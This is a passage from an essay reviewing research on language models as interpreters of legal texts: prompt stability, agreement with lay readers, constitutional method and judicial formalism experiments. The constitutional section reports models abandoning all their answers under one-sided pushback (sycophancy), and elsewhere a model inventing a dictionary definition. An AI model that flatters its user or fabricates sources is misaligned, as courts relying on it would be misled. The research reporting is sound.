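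Choi's critics have two reasonable complaints. Purushothama and colleagues, who largely agree with him, note that some of the machine-written paraphrases changed the wording substantially, and a model isn't malfunctioning if it gives a different answer to a different question. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which is more favourable to models, objects that Choi reports how widely the probabilities scatter but not how often the verdict flips. The amount of scatter doesn't show how often that happens. If the probability of "covered" varies between 0.55 and 0.95, the verdict is the same every time, but if it varies only between 0.48 and 0.52, the verdict depends on the paraphrase.

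Purushothama and colleagues counted how often models' answers flipped, in a study first issued as *Not ready for the bench*. They gave 15 models 138 short scenarios, each with a clause from an insurance policy and an account of someone's loss, and asked whether the policy covered the loss. The models were GPT-2 (2019), GPT-4 (2023) and thirteen open models from 2024 in the Llama, OLMo, Ministral and Gemma families. The open models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

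Each scenario came with nine versions of the question. One asked whether John is covered, "yes or no", and another put it as "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that John is covered, or that he is not, and two were multiple choice, with the options in opposite orders. The researchers took the model's judgment to be whichever of "yes" or "no" it gave the higher probability as the next word, rather than having it write out an answer.

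When asked the plainest version of the question, three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios, and three more gave the same answer to at least 127. The researchers liken these models to stopped clocks. Across all nine versions of the question, the model gave the same judgment every time in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a scenario.

The test was harsh, which helps explain why only nine of 2,070 scores were perfect. It includes the question of whether you disagree with the statement that John is not covered, which many people would have to read twice. Several of the models are also far smaller than any a judge would use. GPT-4 got five of the nine perfect scores, and in 125 of the 138 scenarios it gave the same judgment for at least seven of the nine versions.

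Awkward questions don't explain all of the variation. Even without the four versions that most often produced an odd answer, the models were unanimous on only a third of the items. Asking whether the model agrees that John is covered, rather than that he is not covered, changed the 70-billion-parameter Llama models' rate of "covered" judgments by about 45 percentage points. A lawyer could easily choose the wording that favors their client.

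Newer models seem to do better. In 2026, Dawson Petersen and two of the same researchers ran a follow-up on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They tested it with and without "reasoning", in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording. Schneider and Anastasopoulos likewise conclude in *Speaking of Language* (2026) that the leading commercial models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how a question is framed.

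*Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, a 2026 test of three of the most capable models available, suggests that stability still depends on which model a court picks. The researchers took tasks from LegalBench, a standard collection of legal test questions, and rewrote the scenarios as a calm layperson might describe them, then as a distressed one might. One model was almost unaffected, but others were more sensitive. The tasks have set answers, so they don't test ordinary meaning, but the results make it hard to argue that instability is inherent in language models.

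### Agreement with people, case by case

The 138 insurance scenarios come from a 2023 survey led by Brandon Waldon, in which more than 1,300 American English speakers judged whether the policyholder was covered. Each scenario has about 30 human answers, so researchers can compare a model's answers with people's for each scenario.

For each scenario, Purushothama and colleagues calculated how strongly a model leaned towards coverage, Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered), and fitted a straight line that uses Δ to predict the percentage of people who said yes. Their main measure is R², the share of the variation in the human percentages that the line accounts for. R² runs from 0 to 1 but doesn't show whether the line slopes up or down, which also matters because the backwards model in the vehicle table would score a perfect 1. For some questions with negations, the line for the large tuned Llama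 model sloped down.

GPT-4 matched human answers best, with an R² of 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.52, and no other model got above 0.27 on any version of the question. Training on a vast amount of English text is clearly not enough to make a model's answers match human ones. The researchers most wanted to test whether such training was enough, so they chose mostly models with little further training.

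The researchers also converted GPT-4's leanings into verdicts, and these matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios. Answering "covered" every time would have matched it in 61%. The 83% slightly overstates how well the method would work for a judge, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between yes and no, and a judge interpreting a new word wouldn't have those answers.

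The paper's example of a large mismatch between GPT-4 and human readers involves a sculptor, Belinda, who fills an upstairs bathtub with paint. The tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers "escape of water", defined as a sudden flow of water from an internal source such as a burst pipe. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, presumably because paint isn't water, but GPT-4 leaned heavily towards coverage, with a Δ of 0.85.

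The prompt may be partly responsible. The researchers had added a sentence telling the models to consider "just how 'internal source' would be understood", and a bathtub is clearly an internal source. If so, the example shows how a prompt can direct attention to the wrong word. Judges face the same problem, because they have to choose which word to ask about.

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, compared models with judges, lawyers and laypeople on questions from real American cases that depended on ordinary or plain meaning. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items. On the items where laypeople had a clear majority, the figure was 83%. It was also 83% in the insurance study, which used different questions, but Martínez and the insurance study's researchers draw opposite conclusions.

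Martínez argues that models can match the lay consensus at least as reliably as courts do, since judges and lawyers often disagree with laypeople too. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should be cautious about using a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time when they can't reliably tell which answers are wrong. Martínez has the stronger argument if the question is whether GPT-4 is worse than a judge's unaided guess about what the public thinks. But a judge who consults a model already has that guess, so the model helps only if it tends to be right where the judge is wrong. An overall agreement rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

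In Martínez's figures, GPT-4 disagreed with laypeople on about one in six of the items where they clearly leaned one way, which suggests that its errors do not fall mainly on questions that people themselves find close.

*Generative Gap Filling* responds that a court can measure how uncertain a model is and be sceptical when necessary. This works only if models are uncertain when they are wrong. Purushothama and colleagues warn against treating the probability of the next word as confidence in the answer. In the example of Belinda's paint, GPT-4's probabilities heavily favoured the wrong answer.

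In Petersen's follow-up, which collected new human answers, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was fairly stable, which was an improvement, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. One possible explanation is that a model that works through a policy step by step reads it more like a lawyer than a policyholder. That might be the better reading of the contract, but it would be worse evidence of ordinary meaning.

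### Matching the spread of people's answers

Kruse simulated Tobia's vehicle survey, published in 2020, by replacing its 2,835 participants with AI agents running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Kruse gave the agents realistic demographic profiles. Their response distributions showed no statistically significant difference from the human ones (Kolmogorov–Smirnov p = 0.915).

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples by drawing a cumulative curve for each, showing the share of the sample at or below each value. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves, D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same source. A p-value of 0.915 therefore means that the gap was small compared with what chance alone would usually produce, not that there is a 91.5% probability that GPT-4o and the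 public agree.

The interpretation of the test depends heavily on what the two samples contained, and "response distributions" could mean several things. If Kruse had tested each object separately, he would have had many p-values to report instead of one. If he pooled all the individual yes and no answers, the test compared little more than the overall share of yeses. The remaining possibility is that each sample was a list of percentages, one for each object.

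The figure of 0.915 is some evidence for this last possibility. Two lists of 25 percentages give a p-value of 0.915, to three decimal places, when the largest gap between their curves is 4/25. Other sample sizes can give the same figure, so this is a guess. If it is correct, the test has the blind spot shown in the vehicle table, and GPT-4o could have swapped the moped's and the skateboard's percentages without changing the result. The test would also miss fairly large differences, because with 25 percentages on each side, the gap has to reach 10/25 to count as significant at the usual 5% level.

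GPT-4o may still have classified the objects correctly. The earlier work on "vehicle" that Pruss and Allen summarise found significant correlations between models and Tobia's participants, so it would be surprising if more of Kruse's agents counted a pogo stick as a vehicle than counted a bus as one. But Kruse's p-value doesn't show that simulated surveys are accurate, at least in the sense that matters to a court. A table of the human and simulated percentages for each object would be much better evidence.

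GPT-4o may have learned the findings of Tobia's survey as well as the language the survey measured, because he published the results four years before the model came out. Kruse discusses this kind of contamination. The cleanest way to rule it out is to run the simulation on a word nobody has surveyed and then survey people about it. Waldon's insurance data have been public since 2023, so contamination could also affect GPT-4's best scores on them, as Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge.

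Other studies suggest that models often understate how much people disagree. InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, predicted more consensus on the insurance scenarios than there was. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, ran a broader comparison of 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Half of the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. Each model answered each question 20 times. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but clustered more tightly, and statistical tests detected a difference between model and human answers. The researchers trimmed extreme answers from both groups before the comparison, so the full human range was wider than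 the one they used.

Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. They call this suggestive and want more research. Their figures concern reasonableness, which is a legal standard rather than the meaning of a word, so they don't transfer directly to a dispute about "landscaping". If the pattern did hold for word meanings, a model's simulation of "the ordinary reader" would match these groups' readings more closely than other people's.

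A model can also rank items in the same order as people do but give them different scores. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated several studies of lay legal judgment with models in place of people. One of his checks was whether models, like laypeople, score legal enforceability highest, consent lower and fairness lowest. He points out that matching the order doesn't show that a model's "4" means the same as a person's "4", and that policymakers would probably rely on the number. A judge has the same difficulty with a simulated survey in which 55% of agents call something a vehicle. If the model's percentages run ten points high, most people would not call it a vehicle.

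### Embedding models instead of chatbots

Kruse's paper is a comment on Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, which makes nearly the opposite recommendation. Gries, a corpus linguist, wants courts to use embedding models, which produce only word vectors, not conversation, so a badly worded question can't bias the output.

Gries treats a word's meaning as a set of features with a prototype at its centre. A car is close to the prototype of a vehicle, and a skateboard is further out. He measures these distances with an embedding model. He demonstrates the method on two models, one built from a 2014 crawl of the web and the other from American English of the 1950s. The second is useful for old statutes, since a chatbot asked about usage in 1955 may draw on much later writing. The method can also handle words that did not exist when the texts were written, which matters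 when asking whether an old rule covers a new invention.

Gries's proposal largely solves the repeatability problem, but a judge still has to choose the texts, the comparison words and the distance at which something no longer counts as a vehicle. A judge could use any of these choices to influence the result, although the losing side can at least see each choice and try a different one.

Grimmelmann and colleagues' objection to measurements inside language models also applies here. An embedding model would need to pass the same case-by-case comparison with surveys that GPT-4 passed, preferably on many words.

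### How far the results carry over to current models

Most of these numbers describe models that few people would now choose.

| Study | Model behind the main result | Released | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldon and colleagues | Ministral 8B | October 2024 | Stability |
| Purushothama and colleagues | GPT-4, the best of 15 | March 2023 | Stability and case-by-case agreement |
| Martínez | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Case-by-case agreement |
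| Kruse | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Spread |
| Petersen and others | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Stability and case-by-case agreement |

The failure rates in the older studies aren't good evidence against a model of late 2026. Judging from GPT-5, a current model would probably give far fewer contradictory answers to the nine insurance questions. Kruse's success isn't good evidence for a newer model either, since later training could move its answers away from ordinary usage as easily as towards it. No study seems yet to have directly compared a model released in 2026 with ordinary readers, word by word.

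The evidence is also narrow. The insurance scenarios, Martínez's cases and Tobia's survey are all in English, and the insurance questions allowed only yes or no answers. Much of the critical work comes from one overlapping group of researchers at Georgetown, who mostly used a single set of scenarios. Martínez's figure of 83% is more valuable because it is independent of that group, though the group's results aren't necessarily wrong.

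### What the researchers recommend

Purushothama and colleagues set two minimum conditions for using a model to interpret texts in court. Its answers must stay stable when the question is framed differently, and they must approximate the judgments of lay readers. The researchers want developers and proponents to show in rigorous experiments that a model meets both conditions before courts rely on its answers.

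For judges who use models anyway, Waldon and colleagues offer a checklist. They recommend open models, whose weights anyone can download and keep, because the opposing party and the appeal court can then question exactly the same system. A closed model, in their phrase, can't be "called to the stand". They also want a record of the following:

- the model's exact name and version, and for a closed model the date and the interface
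- every prompt and every answer in full
- the temperature (the setting for random variation), the random seed and the maximum length of an answer
- how much earlier conversation the model could draw on

When Waldon and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT carried information over from a user's earlier chats unless the user switched to a temporary one. A judge who had already discussed a case with it might therefore get a different definition than another user would.

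Waldon and colleagues, like Newsom, want judges to try several models and prompts and report all the results. Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning*, similarly proposes generating many repeated answers and sorting them into categories at two levels to look for patterns that no single answer would reveal. Kruse's "Ordinary Meaning Bot" instead has a locked prompt, so that a judge can't keep rewording the question until a convenient answer turns up. But locking the prompt would also hide any instability, since nobody would see what other wordings produce. It would be safer to test many prompts first and lock one afterwards.

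Waldon and colleagues add that judges should verify any factual claim a model makes and bring in people who know linguistics and AI. In one of their later trials, Ministral supported an argument about "physically restrained" with a made-up dictionary definition.

A court that follows the checklist's advice to prefer open models may have to accept somewhat less accurate answers so that the losing side can check them, a drawback the checklist doesn't mention. In the insurance study, GPT-4, which is closed, came closest to human readers, and the best open model came second.

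## Constitutional questions and other hard cases

A survey can show whether people call a moped a vehicle, and a judge can check a model's answer against it. Surveys are much less help in interpreting the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees "the equal protection of the laws". Most readers understand each of those words, but they disagree about whether a university violates the guarantee by considering an applicant's race. A survey could measure that disagreement but not resolve it.

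Some parts of the U.S. Constitution are much easier to read than others. Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026) cites the rules that House members must be at least 25 and that senators serve six-year terms. Rules like these rarely cause disputes. Most of the interesting arguments are about open-ended phrases, which an interpreter has to choose a method for before applying.

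### Four ways to read the same clause

American judges and scholars mostly draw on these methods, often in combination:

- Original meaning: the judge asks what the words conveyed to the public when they became law.
- Precedent: the judge follows what courts have already decided about the clause.
- Purpose: the judge asks what problem the clause addresses and reads it so that it deals with that problem.
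- Moral reading: the judge treats the phrase as stating a moral principle and works out what that principle requires today.

The choice between original and evolving meaning can decide a case. In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't strip a soldier of his citizenship for wartime desertion. It reasoned that the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" draws its meaning from "evolving standards of decency". A judge looking for the original meaning would ask what Americans thought in 1791, when they accepted death as a punishment for desertion.

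In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) explain that people fight over interpretive method more in constitutional law than elsewhere because voters can rarely undo a Supreme Court ruling they dislike, and the justices hold office for life. Undoing a ruling by amendment requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

Much of the disagreement is between formalists and realists. Formalists think the law usually supplies an answer and that judges should keep their own moral and political views out of their decisions. Realists doubt that judges can do this in hard cases, and think the law is often better when they don't try. Many supporters of original meaning are formalists who argue that unelected judges have no mandate to impose their values. Realists reply that the decision to follow original meaning is itself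 moral and political.

These formalists would seem to want a machine that finds original meaning accurately and applies it without bias. Kieffaber (2025) calls Judge Newsom's trampoline opinion the "Deep Blue moment" for law, after the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. But constitutional lawyers, unlike chess players, don't agree on what counts as success.

Coan and Surden show how a model can choose a method of interpretation without the user noticing. The Third Amendment forbids quartering soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. Coan and Surden asked two leading models of 2024 whether it stops the governor of Colorado from moving into somebody's home. GPT-4o's answer was that the amendment doesn't apply, because a governor isn't a soldier. Claude 3 Opus's was that it does, because courts have extended it to "any agent of the government".

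The first answer follows the literal words and the second follows the purpose, but neither mentions the choice between them. The second also seems wrong about the case law, since a federal judge in Nevada held in 2015 that city police officers aren't soldiers under the amendment. When Coan and Surden asked for several perspectives instead of a verdict, both models set out competing readings.

### Naming the method in the prompt

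Coan and Surden then gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the constitutional questions from two divisive Supreme Court cases. *Dobbs* (2022) ended the constitutional right to abortion, and *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023) ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The researchers prompted each model to write a three-page opinion as a Supreme Court Justice, based on the law as of June 1, 2022, before either ruling.

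One version of the prompt named no method. Another asked for the "liberal, living-constitutionalist" approach of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, who let constitutional rights develop over time. Two more asked for original public meaning, described either in a few words or at length. The longer description told the model that a meaning is settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise, the judge may turn to precedent, constitutional structure or moral reasoning. Both models gave the same answers:

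| Method named in the prompt | Are all bans on abortion before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter* and bar race as a factor in admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Original meaning, short description | No | Yes |
| Original meaning, long description | Yes | Yes |

(Viability is the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, and *Grutter* is the 2003 ruling that had allowed universities to consider race.)

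The abortion column is the most informative because its two originalist prompts name the same method but led to opposite results. Whoever writes the description of originalism may therefore also be deciding the case. The bottom-right answer is less certain because Coan and Surden's table conflicts with their discussion, where they describe both models as following precedent on both questions under the long description.

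Coan and Surden read the first row as a sign that models favor precedent by default. But the prompt included an instruction to answer based on the law as of June 2022, so the models may just have been following it.

The originalist answers on admissions surprised them more. According to them, scholars fairly widely agree that affirmative action is compatible with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, yet both models rejected it. One explanation they offer is that the training text links originalism with political conservatism. If that's right, the models were predicting how a conservative judge would vote rather than working out what the words meant in 1868.

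### Pushback and advocacy

Coan and Surden also gave the models standard counterarguments and asked them to reconsider. Both models reversed all eight of their answers. Coan and Surden attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to produce whatever the user seems to want.

The test's design encouraged that result, though. The follow-up prompt on abortion listed about ten points against the model's answer and none for it, then told the model to "rewrite your decision". A law clerk who got that note from a judge might well change the answer too. Coan and Surden call the exercise a simple simulation, not a robust experiment.

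In a fairer test, the model sees both sides' arguments at once, as a court would. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, describes such a test, which he ran with the computer scientist David Lillis. They used appeal court cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models of varying quality wrote the best arguments they could for each side. Other models then judged the cases over 24,000 runs, with the advocates assigned to sides at random.

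Because sides were assigned at random, any advantage for one advocate had to come from its arguments and not from the merits of its side. All 20 models or set-ups used as judges favoured the stronger advocates. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

The right figure isn't obvious. A judge who sided with each advocate exactly half of the time would be ignoring the quality of the arguments, which is a strange way to decide a case that divided experienced judges. A rate of 63% could be reasonable, but 90% is hard to defend because the result would depend almost entirely on who could afford the better advocate. Suttle points out that nobody knows how human judges would score.

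### Whether a model removes the judge's choices

Coan and Surden's main claim, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment", is that a judge who hands a constitutional question to a model only moves the moral or political choice it involves. That choice could now be in the wording of the prompt, in the model's training, or in the decision to use a model at all, though the judge may feel that no choice is left.

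The best reply is that somebody has to choose, but it matters who does it and when. If a court adopted a locked prompt like Kruse's, named a single method in it and published it before any case arrived, the choice of method would still be political, but the public could see it and argue about it. Coan and Surden admit that their comparison with physics is rough, and their argument doesn't show that the total amount of discretion stays the same. Their results even support the reply a little, since two companies' models agreed on all eight answers once the prompt was fixed.

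This is a good objection to the word "conservation" but a less convincing proposal. People would fight over who writes the prompt instead of who becomes a judge, and the abortion answers suggest that even a few extra sentences would be worth fighting over. Judging by the admissions answers, a court could also agree on originalism, name it in the prompt, and still get a model's impression of how originalists vote.

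A model also has to tell methods apart. In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) asked four models which methods of interpretation appear in individual sentences from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The models' average F₁ scores ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100, where F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), P is the share of a model's labels that were right, and R is the share of true cases it found. Arguments from a provision's wording were usually the easiest to spot, and arguments from its place in the wider legal system were usually the hardest. These are decent scores, but recognising a method in a finished judgment is probably easier than applying it to a new case.

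Some judges hope that AI will help determine original meaning. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Calvert, 2024) reports that Judge John K. Bush of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thinks it eventually may. One obvious approach is to train a model only on texts from the period, so that later usage can't affect its answers. No one seems to have published a test of such a model on constitutional questions. The 1950s word vectors that Gries used are a step toward such a model, but they can only be used to measure how close words are to each other.

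A founding-era model would have far less text to learn from than a modern one, most of it written by a narrow, educated group. Developers would also have to teach it to answer questions, and modern examples could reintroduce modern usage. Even a perfect model would not settle every case. Many originalists accept that a clause whose meaning was clear in 1791 can still require judgment when the case involves a technology nobody had imagined.

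Coan and Surden are more hopeful about easy constitutional cases, where all the usual methods lead to the same answer. They suggest that models might decide some of these, and perhaps even sort the easy cases from the hard ones. The sorting worries me more than the deciding would, 

 

since neither model's answer about the governor gave any sign that the question was open to dispute.

### Unikowsky's Supreme Court tests

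Adam Unikowsky, the lawyer who asked Claude for judicial opinions, has tested models on harder material than most researchers have. In June 2024 he gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs in every case the Supreme Court had heard in full and decided so far that term. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes his conclusion that Claude was "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now". Claude decided 27 of the 37 cases (73%) the same way the Court did.

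Most of those rulings came out after the model did, so it could not have memorised them. But the Court typically reverses the lower court in about two-thirds of the cases it takes, so always guessing "reverse" would have scored nearly as well. Agreement with the Court is also an odd measure of quality when the Justices disagree, because a model that sided with the dissent may have had the better argument.

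Other lawyers have been impressed by the reasoning as well as the votes. Justice Elena Kagan told a conference in July 2025 that Claude had done an excellent analysis of a dispute over the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Centennial Man (2025), a blog that reposted Bloomberg Law's account, notes that she was discussing one of Unikowsky's experiments. Kagan was well placed to judge, having written both majority and dissenting opinions on the clause.

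*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how Unikowsky later tested Claude Opus 4 as an advocate. He gave it the briefs and main precedents from a case he had argued, then had it answer the Justices' actual questions. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Many of the answers sounded plausible, but some missed the point of the question.

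### The war crimes experiment

These tests can't show what drives a model's decisions, because real cases differ in too many ways. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a controlled experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students.

The participants heard an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military officer had supported an army that committed atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

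Spamann and Klöhn gave half of the participants a precedent that did not require specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction, and gave the rest one that did, which favoured reversal. They also varied the defendant's character, which had no obvious bearing on the legal question. He was either a remorseful man who had joined a reconciliation commission after the war or an unrepentant one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

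Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o nearly the same materials and ran each of the four versions 25 times. The main difference was that GPT-4o got summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full texts were too long for it to process. The following table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages are calculated from the differences and effects that Posner and Saran report, so some could be off by a percentage point.

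| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o and the students were formalists, who followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges were closer to realists. The first row supports this best, because when the precedent favoured convicting a sympathetic man, GPT-4o always upheld the conviction and most of the judges didn't.

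In the rest of the table, GPT-4o looks less strict. When the precedent favoured reversal, it still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time, and the students followed the precedent more often than it did. Posner and Saran suspect GPT-4o is biased towards affirming, perhaps because appeal courts usually affirm. The precedent was only persuasive, so nobody had to follow it.

Oddly, the judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent was against it, which no theory of good judging supports. With only about eight judges per version, this could easily be chance.

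No judge mentioned sympathy in the written explanations, despite its influence. GPT-4o's votes somewhat resembled the students', but its explanations differed. It cited precedent in 99% of them and policy in none, while the students discussed policy in 63% of theirs.

### Trying to make the model a realist

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. Telling it to consider sympathy didn't produce a sympathy effect, but it did weaken the influence of precedent. They also gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 thought experiment in which five fictional judges with different philosophies try trapped cavers who ate a companion to survive. GPT-4o predicted that Fuller's judges would split over the war crimes appeal, but when they asked it to decide the appeal itself using each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. As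 a "realist", it gave moral and policy reasons for the outcome that precedent already favoured.

This looks like the opposite of Coan and Surden's result, where naming a method often changed the answer. One possible explanation is that American writing about originalism and abortion often reaches the same conclusion, which a model can reproduce, while very little writing describes how a legal realist would rule on specific direction. If so, naming a method may work best in cases where the method's answer is already well known, and judges need the model least in those cases.

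Posner and Saran's explanation is that models learn the "official story" of judging from opinions, which present decisions as the product of rules and precedents even when something else influenced the judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes the related objection that even a model that accurately predicted good judges' rulings would be relying on patterns in legal texts, not on the kind of reasons that a valid decision needs. But the judges in this experiment also seem to have voted for reasons they didn't write down, so human opinions don't fully meet that standard either.

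The pattern mostly held for newer models. In 12 of 14 further runs with different models or settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. A few models did respond to sympathy, though one of them was harsher on the sympathetic defendant.

### A rule, a standard and a damages cap

War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, also repeated an experiment about a car accident that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

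In some versions the case is in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it is in South Dakota, where courts follow a looser standard and pick whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann designed the materials so that the standard would point to the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which person was more sympathetic.

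GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached the answer the designers counted as correct in all 200 runs. The judges reached it 52% of the time. Among the older models, GPT-4o reached it 90% of the time, but GPT-4.1 only 50%, because it applied the law of the shared home state every time, even in Wyoming.

The judges probably did better than their 52% suggests. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that there is only one right answer under the South Dakota standard, which requires judges to weigh several connections, including where the injury happened. Under the Wyoming rule, where the answer is clear, the judges averaged about 77% across the four versions. They also had only 50 minutes and no clerks, and some mixed up where the plaintiff lived.

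Some of their departures were systematic, however. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, compared with 46% in the designers' answers. Posner and Saran suggest that many of them thought the cap was unjust and had more room to avoid it under the vaguer standard.

### Whether stricter judging is better judging

Posner thinks that applying the law rigidly probably doesn't make a language model a good judge. At a lecture in April 2026, he noted that law students do the same and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he sees human departures from the rules as part of how law works. In *Judge AI*, he and Saran argue that such departures help courts avoid absurd or unpopular results.

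The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds. People object to having students as judges because students lack experience and make mistakes, but following precedent isn't one of those mistakes. The argument works only if the professional judges had good reasons for departing from the law, which is the point in dispute.

Parker's case is a better test. Suppose the accident happened in Kansas and the case is in Wyoming, so the rule clearly requires the cap. A woman with permanent scars would then lose two-thirds of what a court decided her injuries were worth because of which side of a state line the car was on. Many people would find that unjust, and judges seem to agree, since fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps.

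GPT-5 applied the cap every time. Only a third of the judges did when Parker was the more sympathetic party, but all of them did when the driver was. The numbers are small, and Posner and Saran found no overall effect of sympathy, but if that difference is real, it counts against judicial discretion. Parker's injuries were the same in both versions, and a judge who thinks the cap is unjust should think so whether or not Parker is likeable.

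The driver also has a claim to fair treatment. He would have to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself, and under the rule he can know in advance which state's law he will face. A judge who quietly picks Nebraska law to help Parker takes that protection away, and if the judge's opinion gives some other reason, the driver has little to appeal against. In a trial court with a clear rule, GPT-5's strictness seems better than what many of the judges did.

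But someone still needs the power to get rid of a bad rule. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment, because it violated the right to a jury trial. The court openly departed from existing law, gave its reasons, and changed the result for every later plaintiff in Parker's position. Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 only which state's law applied, so their experiment can't show whether the model would have done the same.

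## Homogenization: when many interpreters get the same reading from the same models

In Posner and Saran's war crimes comparison, the judges split over a sympathetic defendant even when precedent favoured convicting him, while GPT-4o always upheld the conviction. If each of those judges had asked GPT-4o and followed its answer, they would have been unanimous. A shared model could end a disagreement that no higher court had settled.

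A fall in the variety of readings, reasons or wording across interpreters is called homogenization.

### What counts as homogenization

Suppose ten towns ban vehicles from their parks, and a court in each has to decide whether a scooter is a vehicle. The courts' readings become more alike if nine answer yes instead of six. Their reasons become more alike if all ten discuss the danger to pedestrians and none considers noise or how traffic law uses the word. Their wording becomes more alike if the judgments share stock sentences.

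Shared wording probably does little harm by itself, since two judges can describe the facts in the same phrases and still disagree about whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers scooters. If judges give fewer distinct reasons, the loss is easy to miss because their rulings may not change. But later courts will have fewer arguments to draw on when they have to decide whether the ban covers a delivery robot.

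Consistency is something else. It means deciding like cases alike, and ten courts could do that while giving ten different reasons.

Precedent also makes readings more alike, and lawyers want it to. With precedent, one court chooses the reading after hearing both sides and publishes its reasons, and later courts know they are following it. But if ten judges get the same reading from one chatbot, no court has chosen it for the others, and the judges can appear to have reached it independently.

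Lock-in happens when an early reading becomes the default and the question gets harder to reopen over time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that precedent carries this risk too, but that judges can limit it by deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to decide a question too early. The Eleventh Circuit did something similar in *Snell* by leaving "landscaping" undefined, whereas a chatbot asked the same question usually answers it.

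Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of lock-in from social science, where researchers use models to label posts as "toxic". Later researchers treat the labels as ground truth and so adopt the meaning of "toxic" implicit in them. Something similar could happen in law if judges included model-written definitions in published judgments and later models were trained on those judgments.

### Ambiguity collapse

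Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model settles on one of several legitimate readings. It can happen in a single answer, while homogenization happens across many. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the term to words with several distinct meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to someone's body, feelings or reputation, and to words with one meaning but unclear boundaries, such as "tall". They exclude words that have one clearly correct sense in context. They accept that a model often has to pick a reading to be useful, so they object only when the choice does damage.

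They sort the damage into three levels. At the process level, people stop interpreting texts themselves. A judge who already has a model's answer may never compare alternative readings, and a student gets less practice. Some of the power to decide what a text means also moves to the companies that build the models.

At the output level, the user sees one reading and may not learn that others exist. The model's choice can also rest on a value judgment that looks like a fact. The paper calls this "normative smuggling". For example, an employer who asks which applicant is most "qualified" may get a name without learning that the model weighted productivity more heavily than leadership.

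At the ecosystem level, where many such answers accumulate, different models may settle a term the same way, which the paper calls monoculture, and early readings may become hard to change. But shared meaning can also break down if models explain "equality" differently to different groups, who will then misunderstand each other when they use the word. Diplomats sometimes leave a clause vague so that states with different aims can all sign, and a model that gives the clause one precise meaning could undo the agreement.

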